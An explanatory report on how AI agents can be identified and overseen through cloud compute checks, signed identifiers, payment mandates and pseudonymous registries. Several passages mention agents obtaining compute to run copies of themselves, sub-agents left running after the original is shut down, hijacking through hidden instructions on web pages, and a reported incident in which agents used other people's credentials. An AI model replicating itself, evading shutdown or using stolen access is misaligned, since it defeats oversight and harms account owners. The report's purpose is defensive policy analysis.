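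SEBI's plans for AI also focus on the responsible firm. IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026) reported its chairman saying in August 2026 that regulated firms remain responsible for the AI tools they use. In mid-November, IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026) reported that forthcoming detailed guidelines would include mandatory disclosures and human supervision of critical decisions. Brokers already report their AI systems to the exchange separately, under NSE's *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2026). But the generic tag doesn't distinguish an AI agent from a simple script. To find out whether an AI agent had placed one of Rohan's orders, an investigator would have to ask his broker, which might not know what was running on his computer.

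## Requests for computing power

An agent that obtains computing power could use it to create more agents, either by starting thousands of copies of itself or by training a new model. A mistake in its instructions could then spread to all of them. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had a method for telling when an agent had created a sub-agent, so someone who shut down the original might leave the others running.

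Large purchases of computing power are also easy to notice. A handful of cloud companies dominate the market, and each has to know how many chips a customer is using to bill them. These companies can end a customer's access at any moment, whereas a government can't call back a chip after it has gone abroad (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*).

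### Oversight by cloud companies

Deployers can attach identifiers to the agents they run, but someone who downloads an open model and runs it on rented chips has no deployer to do this for them. Chan and colleagues suggest in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the cloud company could fill part of this gap. It would look for customers whose deployments use a lot of computing power, work out whether they are running agents, and ask those who are for proof of measures such as identifiers. Large operators have reason to rent chips, because cloud companies may be able to supply them more cheaply and most businesses already rent their IT.

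This proposal is about the agents that will run on the chips, regardless of who orders the chips. Mara's agent rents a server to process survey data, and no agent will run on it. An engineer could rent a thousand chips without using an agent, then run thousands of agents on them. A rule that only required agents to identify themselves when ordering would cover Mara's harmless request but miss the engineer's. The cloud company therefore needs to know both who placed the order and what the chips will run.

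Deployers have a simpler safeguard against mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest that monitoring software could flag an agent that uses substantial computing power or runs many sub-agents. The deployer could then pause the activity until it confirmed the user's approval, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. If an attacker hijacked Mara's agent to order ten thousand chips, her deployer could stop the order without telling the cloud company anything about her.

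### Converting between units

Rules on AI training often count the arithmetic operations involved, and a common threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Egan and Heim note that cloud companies bill by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour) and can convert between chip-hours and operations.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. These are round figures for illustration, and both speeds and prices vary widely. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so one chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Then

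10<sup>26</sup> / (1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup>) ≈ 69 million chip-hours, or about $139 million

The table converts some smaller requests on the same assumptions, counting a month as 30 days.

| Request | Chip-hours | Cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip for four hours | 4 | $8 | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Eight chips for a week | 1,344 | $2,700 | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 750 chips for a month | 540,000 | $1.1 million | 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
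| 10,000 chips for a month | 7.2 million | $14.4 million | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| A training run at the threshold | 69 million | $139 million | 10<sup>26</sup> |

An order for ten thousand chips for a month would reach only a tenth of the threshold, though it would be alarming if it came from an AI agent that books travel.

An operation means the same thing on any chip, but the cloud company can only estimate how many were performed, because a chip that is waiting for data performs fewer than it could. Chip-hours appear on the invoice, but each one yields more operations as chips improve. If a new chip is four times as fast and costs twice as much, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take only 17 million chip-hours and $69 million. A threshold in chip-hours or money would therefore need regular revision. The advantage of money for agents is that a principal can set a spending limit before the agent starts.

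The number of agents running at once is closer to what worries Chan and colleagues, but a cloud company can't easily count them from outside. For example, if eight chips can run 100 agents at once on an open model, they might run 1,000 on a smaller model and only ten on a larger one. The company would have to rely on the customer to report the number.

A fifth unit is the capacity a customer can use at any one moment. A US government rule on foreign data centres, which came into force on 19 November 2026, uses this measure. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that peaks at 1,000 trillion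 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips.

At 40% of their peak speed, the useful speed assumed above, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But a capacity threshold would apply to them from the first day. It therefore suits fleets of agents better, since the number of agents that can run at once depends on how many chips are available.

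### Why a training threshold misses agents

If an agent built on an open model copied itself to a rented server with eight chips and ran there for a week, it would use about 1/50,000 of the computing power of a training run at the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On the earlier assumption of 100 agents for every eight chips, a fleet of 10,000 agents would need 800 chips. The fleet could run for almost ten years before its total reached the threshold, far longer than a scam or a hacking campaign would last.

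An agent that uses a deployer's model might not need AI chips of its own. The model would stay on the deployer's servers, and the software that sends it instructions could run on an ordinary machine like the one Mara's agent rents. A threshold in chip-hours would not apply to that machine. But the deployer could still see the activity, so the cloud company is not the only one that could stop it.

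The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold is becoming less reliable even for its original purpose. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing power than that to train. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training, and warns that international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips could miss dangerous work on smaller ones.

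Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. That would cover more models, but on the assumptions above, reaching it would still take about $14 million of rented chips and about 5,000 times as much computing as the eight-chip server does in its week.

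The company's disclosure weakens a threshold on rented computing power slightly less than it weakens one on finished models. Egan and Heim estimate that developers may use two to four times as much computing power as the training itself requires, because they repeat and refine their work. A customer who had rented 10<sup>26</sup> operations might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

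Kaplan's post discusses another measure of progress: how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies use limits based partly on this measure to decide when to hold back. Cloud companies couldn't use it to decide which customers to check, because they normally have no access to customers' test results.

### Customer checks, proposed and in force

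Banks have to verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim proposed that the US government impose a similar duty on cloud companies for customers who use about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of 2023. They cite an estimate that GPT-4, one of these models, cost $50 million to train.

A cloud company would verify each customer's legal identity and find out who owns or controls the customer. It would ask in broad terms what the computing power was for, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. It would also keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

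Egan and Heim expected this to affect few people. They predicted that nearly all customers would be either far below the threshold or well above it, since training a leading model took so much more computing power than anything else. Customers at that scale usually negotiate with a sales team, and the cloud company may already check that they can pay. The prediction covers only AI development, and the paper explicitly excludes the computing power needed to run finished models. A fleet of agents could easily fall between those two groups, using enough computing power to matter but not enough to trigger a warning.

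The paper mentions agents in a footnote, which describes a hypothetical AI that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. The footnote says that cloud companies should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. This would stop an agent from opening an account in its own name, but not from using a real person's account, with or without permission.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed customer checks for cloud companies. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether those customers were using American data centres to train AI models. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which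 is based on a copy from March 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

The rule that came into force in November 2026 has the narrower purpose of stopping companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo from renting advanced American chips abroad. Foreign data centres need a licence to supply such companies with computing power above the threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that data centres already serving them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

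Unlike Egan and Heim's proposal, this rule covers running advanced models as well as training them. But the checks in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concern the customer's ownership and headquarters, while those in the 2024 proposal concerned identity and training. Neither set appears to cover whether the customer is an AI agent or whether an agent placed the order. A Chinese company that rented a thousand chips in Malaysia would need to go through the licensing system even if a person placed the order, while an agent acting for a German company could rent the same chips without disclosing that it was an agent.

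A duty to check also does little if nobody enforces it. Egan and Heim point out that US banks largely failed to file the cash reports the law required until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting. The penalty also made customers more evasive.

### Whether agents can obtain computing power unaided

Researchers who test whether AI models can obtain computing power and run copies of themselves on it usually divide the task into steps: getting money, opening an account, passing any identity check, renting a machine, installing a model on it and keeping it running. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, models could set up machines from cloud companies, but they struggled with identity checks and keeping copies of themselves running reliably.

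Those results suggest that a customer check was a real obstacle at the time. They are much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. An agent that succeeds at each step in a test also might not be able to complete the whole sequence against a company trying to stop it.

An agent may not have to rent computing power if it can use someone else's account. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion. If an agent takes over a cloud account, the customer check doesn't help, because the real owner has already passed it.

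A cloud company could make a stolen account less useful by requiring an identifier that traces to the same principal as the account. But an agent could omit the identifier and pass as an ordinary program. The cloud company can't treat every automated request alike, as Indian brokers do, because companies use simple scripts to rent and release machines all day. It could instead require either an agent's identifier or a person's confirmation for requests above a certain number of AI chips. A business that relies on scripts could approve them once, with a limit on how many chips they may rent.

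### A lower threshold for agents

Egan and Heim suggest combining light checks on all cloud customers with thorough checks above the threshold for leading models. The same structure would suit agents, with an identifier at the lower level and an inquiry into the customer's purpose at the higher one.

The lower threshold has to exempt a student who rents one chip for an afternoon but cover an agent that runs for weeks on very little computing power, so it has to be cumulative. Suppose a cloud company asks for an identifier once an agent's rentals for one principal pass 200 chip-hours in a month, or $400 at the price assumed above. The student's four hours would be exempt. An agent running continuously on eight chips would reach the limit early on the second day, and one on a single chip would reach it on the ninth.

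Many honest researchers would also exceed the 200 chip-hour threshold, so the consequence would have to be mild. The software would attach an identifier to their requests and let the work continue. The cloud company already has the account holder's name, but with the identifier it could also find out which deployer to contact if the agent misbehaved. Nobody has tested a threshold at this level, and the right number would depend on how much computing power a capable open model needs, which keeps changing.

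### Several suppliers, private hardware and confidential work

A customer can try to stay below any threshold by renting from several companies, much like structuring payments. This is much easier for running agents than for training a model, because training works best on one large cluster with fast connections between the chips. Copies of an agent can work separately, so eight chips from each of forty companies can run as many agents as 320 chips from one.

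Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information to find such customers. US competition law may restrict this, although the authorities have said companies can share information about cyber threats. The companies could also use private set intersection, which reveals the names that appear on both companies' lists without revealing the others. That works only if the customer uses the same name with both companies, so a customer could evade it by using shell companies. A traceable identifier would help if it led to the principal behind each rental, but not if every sub-agent had an unrelated identifier.

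The November 2026 rule adds up capacity across data centres that operate as a linked whole. It also applies to indirect access, which should make it harder for customers to hide behind a reseller. But Morrison Foerster describe no similar total across unconnected companies, so a customer who rented 400 chips from each of two such companies might stay below the threshold at both.

Customers could also move to a country with weaker rules. Egan and Heim accept that checks in the US alone would drive some away, and they recommend an international body to align standards. Governments have more leverage over data centres than over shops, because data centres need advanced chips. The US rule controls the chips that foreign data centres use, so it reaches those data centres wherever their customers are.

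Private hardware is a bigger gap, because no cloud company sees what runs on it. If a chip costs $30,000, a developer who wanted to complete a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips, costing almost $1 billion, and few organisations could buy that many unnoticed. Eight chips would cost $240,000, as much as renting them for about 21 months. A criminal group or a medium-sized company could afford that, and smaller models need even less hardware.

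Egan and Heim leave open whether their scheme could extend to companies' own data centres. This would probably require new legal authority and would only make sense for very large data centres. For smaller ones, the remaining safeguard is that an agent still has to deal with banks, phone companies and other service providers, which can ask for an identifier themselves. Private hardware is also less useful to an agent acting without a principal, because someone has to take delivery of the chips and install them.

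Monitoring deployments could compromise the confidentiality of a cloud company's customers. Chan and colleagues warn that cloud companies could infer sensitive information this way, and that because a few companies dominate the market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Attackers could also steal the information if a company's security was poor.

A threshold on chip-hours avoids most of this because the company already tracks them for billing. Egan and Heim say the company wouldn't need to look at a customer's code or data. It could learn a little more from the type of chips a customer orders and how they are connected, since training tends to need a different arrangement from other uses.

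These clues are much weaker evidence that a customer is running agents. A chatbot, a translation service and a fleet of agents may all use the same model on the same chips. Some cloud companies also offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Working out whether a large deployment consists of agents, the second step in Chan and colleagues' proposal, is therefore the hardest step to carry out without intruding on customers.

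The cloud company could instead ask customers what the chips are for. Egan and Heim admit that a statement of purpose is difficult to verify, and someone planning a crime would lie. But the question would give an honest operator a reason to set up identifiers before renting the chips. If a customer lied, the company would have grounds to close the account once a victim's complaint showed that agents were running there.

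## What the identifier contains, who can read it and how it is checked

Requiring an identifier for an action leaves open how much the identifier should reveal, and to whom. An identifier that helps police find a scammer's account could also let an advertiser track an honest user from shop to shop. The recipient also needs a way to check the identifier, because anyone can make one up.

### Levels of detail

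Several levels lie between a bare sign that an agent was involved and an identifier for one running copy of the agent. The table shows what an airline could learn from Mara's ticket order at each level, and for which actions that level might be enough. The matches between levels and actions are judgments about the stakes of each action and don't come from any standard.

| What the identifier shows | What the airline would learn | Where this might be enough |
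|---|---|---|
| An agent was involved | Software placed the order | Ordinary card purchases |
| The company running the agent | Which deployer to contact | Reading pages on a busy site |
| The system | Which version of the deployer's agent placed the order | Securities orders, where an exchange may need to halt a faulty version |
| The account, under a pseudonym | The same customer ordered last week, but not her name | Adding up small payments |
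| The instance | Which running copy placed the order | Calls to strangers, large chip rentals, and DNA orders where the supplier also checks the customer |
| The principal | Mara's name | Opening a bank account |

An identifier can pinpoint an agent without revealing anything about its user. If the instance string is random, the airline can't trace it to Mara without the deployer's help. Her name alone wouldn't show which of her three agents had gone wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a user identifier perhaps only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system connects to critical infrastructure.

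### Naming systems, instances and sub-agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues use a two-part format, `system:instance`. Mara's agent might be `traveller-3:7f3a`. Every copy of that version has the same first part, and only hers has the second. The two parts help identify the source of a problem. If an airline receives bad orders from a hundred instances of one system, the system is probably at fault. If all the bad orders come from one instance, someone may have hijacked it.

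The first part of the identifier should change whenever the underlying model does. A system that a customer has trained further on their own data is a new system, and needs a new identifier that links to the original's. A deployer can make these changes automatically, so they are much less of a burden than re-registering a trading algorithm in India.

Each sub-agent gets its own instance string and, as in the scam-call scenario, a link to its parent. Investigators can follow these links upwards, and a deployer that shuts down `7f3a` can follow them downwards to stop that agent's sub-agents.

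Agent IDs need rules for copying, which human identity documents do not. If Mara duplicates a session and continues both versions, each has an equal claim to be the original. Chan and colleagues would treat the versions as separate instances, each with its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. They tentatively suggest keeping the old ID when a user reopens a saved session, because the agent's earlier behaviour is still relevant. If two instances merge into a third, the third would get a new ID linked to both, since the originals may continue independently.

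Links between related agents are more useful if they include times, because the deployer can then tell which copies of an agent inherited a problem. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions at 10:05, and someone makes 500 copies of the agent at 10:10. All 500 copies inherit the instructions, and the deployer should stop them. If the agent instead reads the page at 10:15, the copies are unaffected unless they visit the page too.

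Deployers can't see every merger. A user might send questions to two hosted agents from different companies and have a program on a laptop combine the answers. Each company sees an ordinary session and doesn't know that a third system exists. A deployer could look for hidden copies by comparing what a user types into different sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and appropriate only in high-stakes areas, if at all.

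Hadfield and colleagues say an ID system must work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and for agents that last 20 years. Registering each short-lived agent with an outside body would be wasteful. The deployer could issue those identifiers itself and record each agent's parent, so that only the parent would need to be registered. For an agent that lasts years, a history of past incidents becomes more valuable, but so does the record of its principal's life.

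### Facts attached to the string

In Chan and colleagues' tentative design, a basic ID would link to a description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of its parents and sub-agents. Hadfield and colleagues propose a fuller "agent profile", which would list the model and other components, the principal, what the agent may do, and who gave it that permission. For websites, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) describes a file in which an operator publishes its identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. A site owner could compare the stated rate with the actual one and slow down an agent that exceeds it.

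Recipients need different facts. A cloud company may need to know how many chips an agent has permission to rent, while an airline doesn't. The first recipient also has to pass some facts on. Chan and colleagues say a bank that handles an agent's payment should pass the agent's ID on to the person receiving the money, who can't see what the agent sent to the bank.

The facts attached to an ID can be wrong even when the ID is genuine. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original safety documentation, at least until April 2024. If a newer version's ID had linked to that documentation, readers would have found an accurate description of an older model.

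A certificate can quickly go out of date. Chan and colleagues imagine a trusted third party that reads an agent's whole history, finds no sign of hijacking, and adds a certificate to its ID. The certificate would cover only the history up to that moment, so an attacker could still hijack the agent through the next page it reads. The third party would also see everything the principal had told the agent.

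### Three attacks on an identifier

An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a real one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues match each attack with an existing defence.

To alter an ID in transit, an attacker has to intercept the message between Mara's agent and the airline. The usual defence is TLS, the encryption that browsers use to protect passwords and card numbers. With TLS, the airline's computer would detect the change and reject the message.

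Mara's deployer needs to sign its IDs digitally so that others can detect forged ones. Encryption isn't enough, because an attacker could invent an ID, claim that the deployer issued it, and send it over a secure connection. Producing the signature requires a private key, which the deployer keeps secret. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, which the deployer publishes.

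Signing only the ID still wouldn't protect Mara if an attacker copied her agent's genuine ID and its signature and attached them to a scam. The signature would pass because the deployer did sign that ID. To prevent this, the deployer has to sign the ID together with the specific request or message, so that the signature fails if someone moves it to another. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that ties claims about the origin of a picture or document to its content.

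A similar defence exists against the theft of access tokens, the strings programs present to show they have logged in. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tie a token to a key held by the program, so that a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it.

None of these defences helps if an attacker hijacks the agent. The ID on the resulting order is then correct, and only the log can show that the instructions came from someone else. The recipient also has to trust whoever issued the ID, because a criminal could set up as a deployer and sign valid IDs for scam agents.

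### One signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a method for signing automated requests to websites. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a draft on 1 September 2026, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version.

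Suppose Mara's deployer owns the domain agents.example. The deployer creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on that domain. When Mara's agent requests the conference page, the deployer's software adds three headers to the request. The first holds the signature. The second lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's creation and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. The third gives the web address where the site can find the public key.

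The conference site fetches the published keys, picks the one with the matching fingerprint, and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the keys for later requests. If the check passes, the site can record, slow down or block agents.example, as it might now do with an IP address.

The address serves as the identifier, so sites can still recognize the deployer after it replaces its keys. But a site has to look up the address and key as a pair. Otherwise an attacker could name Mara's deployer as the sender and sign the request with their own valid key. If the site had stored that key from an earlier visit, it would accept the signature and attribute the request to the deployer, which would have no way to notice.

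The signature must cover at least the name of the site and the sender's key address, but it can leave out the page and the content of an order. Anyone who obtained the headers could therefore reuse them for a different request to the same site until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and the one in their example lasts about three hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about one minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen an ordinary signature before.

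This weakness matters when Mara's agent buys a ticket, because a signature that doesn't cover the content of the order can't show whether the agent asked for one ticket or forty. It hardly matters when an agent reads a public page. The deployer can fix the weakness by also signing a digest, a short code calculated from the order. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but a rule should require it for purchases and other actions with consequences.

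Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, raised a wider concern that such signatures might not be secure enough for the purpose. He and a colleague proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which should make a copy useless on any other connection.

The deployer also can't cancel a stolen key quickly. It can remove the key from the published list, but each site continues to accept the key until it refreshes its copy of the list, which the draft's example allows it to keep for a day. Until then, the thief could sign requests in the deployer's name.

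A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the request. As Meunier and Major stress, it doesn't prove that the agent is harmless or has permission to act. An operator with a bad record can also start again at a new address. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

The signer may not be the deployer. Some agents work through browsers that another company hosts, and Lee explains in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare counts such traffic as a "signed agent" when the hosting platform signs it. If Mara's deployer rented its browsers this way, the signature might identify only the browser company to the conference site.

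### One agent purchase

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both systems for agent purchases, build on Web Bot Auth. Mara's agent might use either one to buy her plane ticket.

First, the agent has to be registered with the card network. Visa and Mastercard each began by hosting their own list of registered agents' public keys, according to Lohe and Allen in *Securing agentic commerce*. An airline can therefore look up the key in the network's list instead of deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar website.

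While the agent compares flights, it signs its requests with a browsing tag. When it is ready to buy, it switches to a payment tag. Each signature also contains a nonce, a string that the agent uses only once. Cloudflare can, on the airline's behalf, confirm that the signature hasn't expired, reject any nonce it has seen recently, check the tag, and verify the signature with the registered key. If a thief copied a request and sent it again, the request would fail the nonce check.

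The airline may also want to know whose agent it is. Visa lets the agent indicate whether the consumer has an account with the shop or has dealt with it before. Visa's *From bot to buyer* says shops can use this information to treat the agent like a logged-in customer. For Mara, that could mean getting her usual seat and her frequent-flyer points, but her agent would no longer be anonymous to the airline.

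To pay, the agent can give the airline a token instead of Mara's card number. The card network can match the token to her card, so her bank knows which customer to charge. A token stolen from the airline should be much less useful than a card number.

All this shows that a registered agent placed the order and that a real account will pay for it. To confirm that Mara wanted the ticket, the airline or the bank also needs a record of what she authorised.

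Google calls such records mandates in its Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025. In the protocol's first version, a principal who is present at the purchase signs the exact basket and price. A principal who will be away signs limits in advance, such as a flight to Lisbon for no more than €300. A further mandate goes to the card network and the bank, showing that an agent was involved and whether the principal was present. The bank can consider this when deciding whether to approve the payment.

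If Mara signed for one ticket and her agent ordered forty, the mandate would show that the agent had exceeded its authority. It would help less if the agent bought a €280 ticket for the wrong day. The purchase would be within her limits, so the airline could reasonably say she had authorised it, and she could reasonably reply that she had not asked for that day. More detailed limits would settle more of these disputes, but would also reveal more about her to the recipient.

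In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises organisations to check the sender's signature and the principal's permission before any consequential action, and then to apply their own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation. The principal should get a receipt. The organisation's limits also work on agents that carry no identifier, including those that act inside a customer's browser and may look exactly like the customer.

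### What the current specifications identify

The airline can learn different things from each specification. The last row shows the research proposal for comparison.

| Specification | Company | Agent | Instance | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, though it may be a browser platform | If the operator gives it a separate key address | No | No |
| Google's signed agent traffic | Google | Google's agent in general | No | No |
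| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The registered developer | Yes | Not by the signature | Through account and payment data |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | The registered developer | Yes | Not by the signature | Through payment data |
| Google's mandates | Not their purpose | Show that an agent was involved | Not their purpose | Yes, through the principal's approval |
| `system:instance` | Through the system's description | Yes | Yes | Only through the deployer's records |

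Google is still experimenting with signing its agent's requests. Rijo reports that the company signs only some of them and advises websites to keep using IP addresses as their main check.

The biggest gap between the research proposals and these systems is the missing instance identifier. A site that knows only the company behind an agent must either tolerate one abusive agent or block everyone who uses the same service. Cloudflare introduced a partial remedy, the Hashed User ID, in November 2026. It lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

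Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), which Rijo describes, argues that when a user visits a site through an agent, the site should be able to recognise them, serve them and hold them accountable as well as it could if they had visited in person. But people who visit in person can often read a page without logging in. If agents' users had to show an account identifier just to read, they would have less privacy than other visitors.

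A deployer could identify the instance without waiting for a new standard, because Web Bot Auth lets agents sign extra headers, and one of these could carry `traveller-3:7f3a`. The signature would protect the string against forgery. If it also covered the content of the request, it would protect against reuse of the string on another order. The string should change with each errand, because Meunier and Major advise against long-lived identifiers and against keys that belong to one human.

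### What an agent's records reveal about its user

A person who gives an agent a task usually explains what they want and why. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares two records of a search for flights. The first, which a browsing history would contain, shows only that someone visited several airline websites. The second, which an agent's instructions could contain, shows that they need a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

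A lasting identifier would let companies link the records of an agent's requests to different services. Flanagan mentions people who use agents to look for affordable housing, manage an illness, or work out whether they can afford to retire. Each service might receive only one harmless request. If every request carried the same identifier, anyone who obtained the services' records could assemble a profile, even if none of the services knew the person's name. A single purchase with a delivery address would then link the whole profile to a name.

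The links between agents make it easier to track people. Suppose one of Mara's sub-agents books a flight and another orders medicine, and both IDs name the same parent. The airline and the pharmacy could discover that they share a customer, even though each sub-agent had its own random string. These links also help investigators find the source of a scam, but it would be safer to keep them in the deployer's records than to send them to every shop.

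Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach more information to identifiers over time. Companies will want to record any patterns of activity that correlate with fraud. They might then rank users, and if they base the ranking on correlations, they can wrongly deny people a service for resembling others who caused trouble. Using an indicator may be unjust even if it predicts fraud accurately.

State surveillance is the most serious part of the objection. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could force a deployer to reveal who uses a particular system. If ordinary page requests carried identifiers, the government could also ask for a list of everyone whose agent had read an opposition party's website. A rule that only courts may see the records offers little protection where the courts do what the government wants. The same records could also leak, or criminals could obtain them.

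People may not be free to opt out, either. If most agents come to deal only with others that carry IDs, someone who refuses one could lose access to much of everyday commerce. Chan and colleagues raise this possibility and say it is unclear whether such a world would be better on balance.

### A different pseudonym for each counterparty

Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators met at a workshop in August 2026 and designed a system to answer some of these concerns. As Hadfield and colleagues describe it, an agent registers with a third party, links itself to a legally responsible person and then receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Pairwise means the identifier belongs to one relationship, so the airline and the pharmacy would see different strings for Mara's agent.

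The proposal doesn't depend on one technique, but a registry could generate the strings with a hash, a function that turns any input into a code that nobody can practically reverse:

pseudonym = hash(secret, principal, counterparty)

The airline always sees the same code for Mara, so it can recognise a returning customer. The pharmacy sees a completely different code because the third input has changed. If the registry's secret were not one of the inputs, the airline could run a list of known names through the function and see which one produced Mara's code.

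A shop can ask the registry to confirm that a pseudonym exists, or request particular facts from the agent's profile. A neutral third party would hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release all or part of it only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues believe industry could start with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation or a new government body.

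This works well against tracking by shops that don't otherwise know the customer. It would let the conference site count requests from one agent without learning what else the agent reads. A site may not need even a pseudonym for page views. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing PACT, a protocol to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users.

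Pseudonyms help much less when the transaction itself contains a name. The airline needs Mara's passport details and the pharmacy needs her address, so the two could match their records without any agent identifier. Wallets, loyalty numbers and email addresses create the same problem.

Pairwise pseudonyms also make it harder to notice harm spread across many services. In the earlier example, a hijacked agent spent eight euros at each of fifty shops, and a shared identifier showed that the orders belonged together. With pairwise pseudonyms, each shop sees a different string, and only the registry can connect them. The shops would have to report small losses to the registry, which would need permission to combine the reports before any court was involved. The registry could then act without revealing a name, for instance by telling the deployer to pause the agent. Hadfield and colleagues require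 legal process for disclosure, but they don't say whether it would also apply to this internal matching.

### Who controls the registry

Pairwise pseudonyms take the power to track people away from shops and give much of it to the registry. The registry knows who is behind every pseudonym. If shops ask it to confirm each one, it also learns where everyone's agents go and when. It could avoid collecting this record of visits by signing short-lived certificates, which shops could check themselves with a stored public key.

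Who runs the registry affects which abuse is most likely. A government registry could require identity documents and punish false entries, but it would also make surveillance easier. Deployers already know their customers, so they could run registries without collecting much new data, but they might be slow to report their own agents' mistakes. Card networks have experience with fraud and disputes, but they have no role when an agent emails a stranger or requests a web page.

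Whoever controls a list of approved agents also has commercial power. The website Agent Community criticises Cloudflare's programme as centralised gatekeeping. Operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and they can drop off the list when their traffic falls too low. A small developer's agent could fail to qualify even if it were honest and properly signed. If websites relied on such a list for essential services, the company that ran it would decide which agents could compete.

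Several competing registries would weaken that power. A principal who lost their registration at one could also apply to another, unless the registries shared the names of people they had banned. A single registry also couldn't tell whether someone had split a large purchase among agents registered elsewhere. Solving either problem would require registries to exchange more information about people, which the pseudonyms were supposed to reduce.

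The workshop's proposal doesn't settle whose courts can open the escrow when a case crosses borders, for example if Mara registers in Portugal and a shop in another country accuses her agent of fraud. Recognising every country's orders would expose dissidents to their own governments, but if registries recognised only domestic orders, many victims would have no remedy because so many traces already end abroad.

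A registry also has to verify the person who registers. A scammer can pay a poor person to lend their name, as money launderers do with bank accounts, and then even a correct trace leads to someone who knows nothing about the calls.

### The debate over what to identify

Engineers at the IETF spent much of 2026 arguing about what agent identity should include. At its November meeting in San Francisco, two working groups jointly discussed a confusion in existing login standards. OAuth, the standard that lets an app act on someone's account without their password, gives each client program an identifier. Flanagan, who attended, writes that engineers haven't always been precise about whether the identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

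The distinction mattered less when most copies of a program behaved alike, but instances of the same agent often behave differently. If Mara's agent creates a sub-agent, the airline might need to know which software the sub-agent runs, who created it, or what it has permission to buy. Flanagan points out that not all of these questions are about identity, and that a service may not need every answer.

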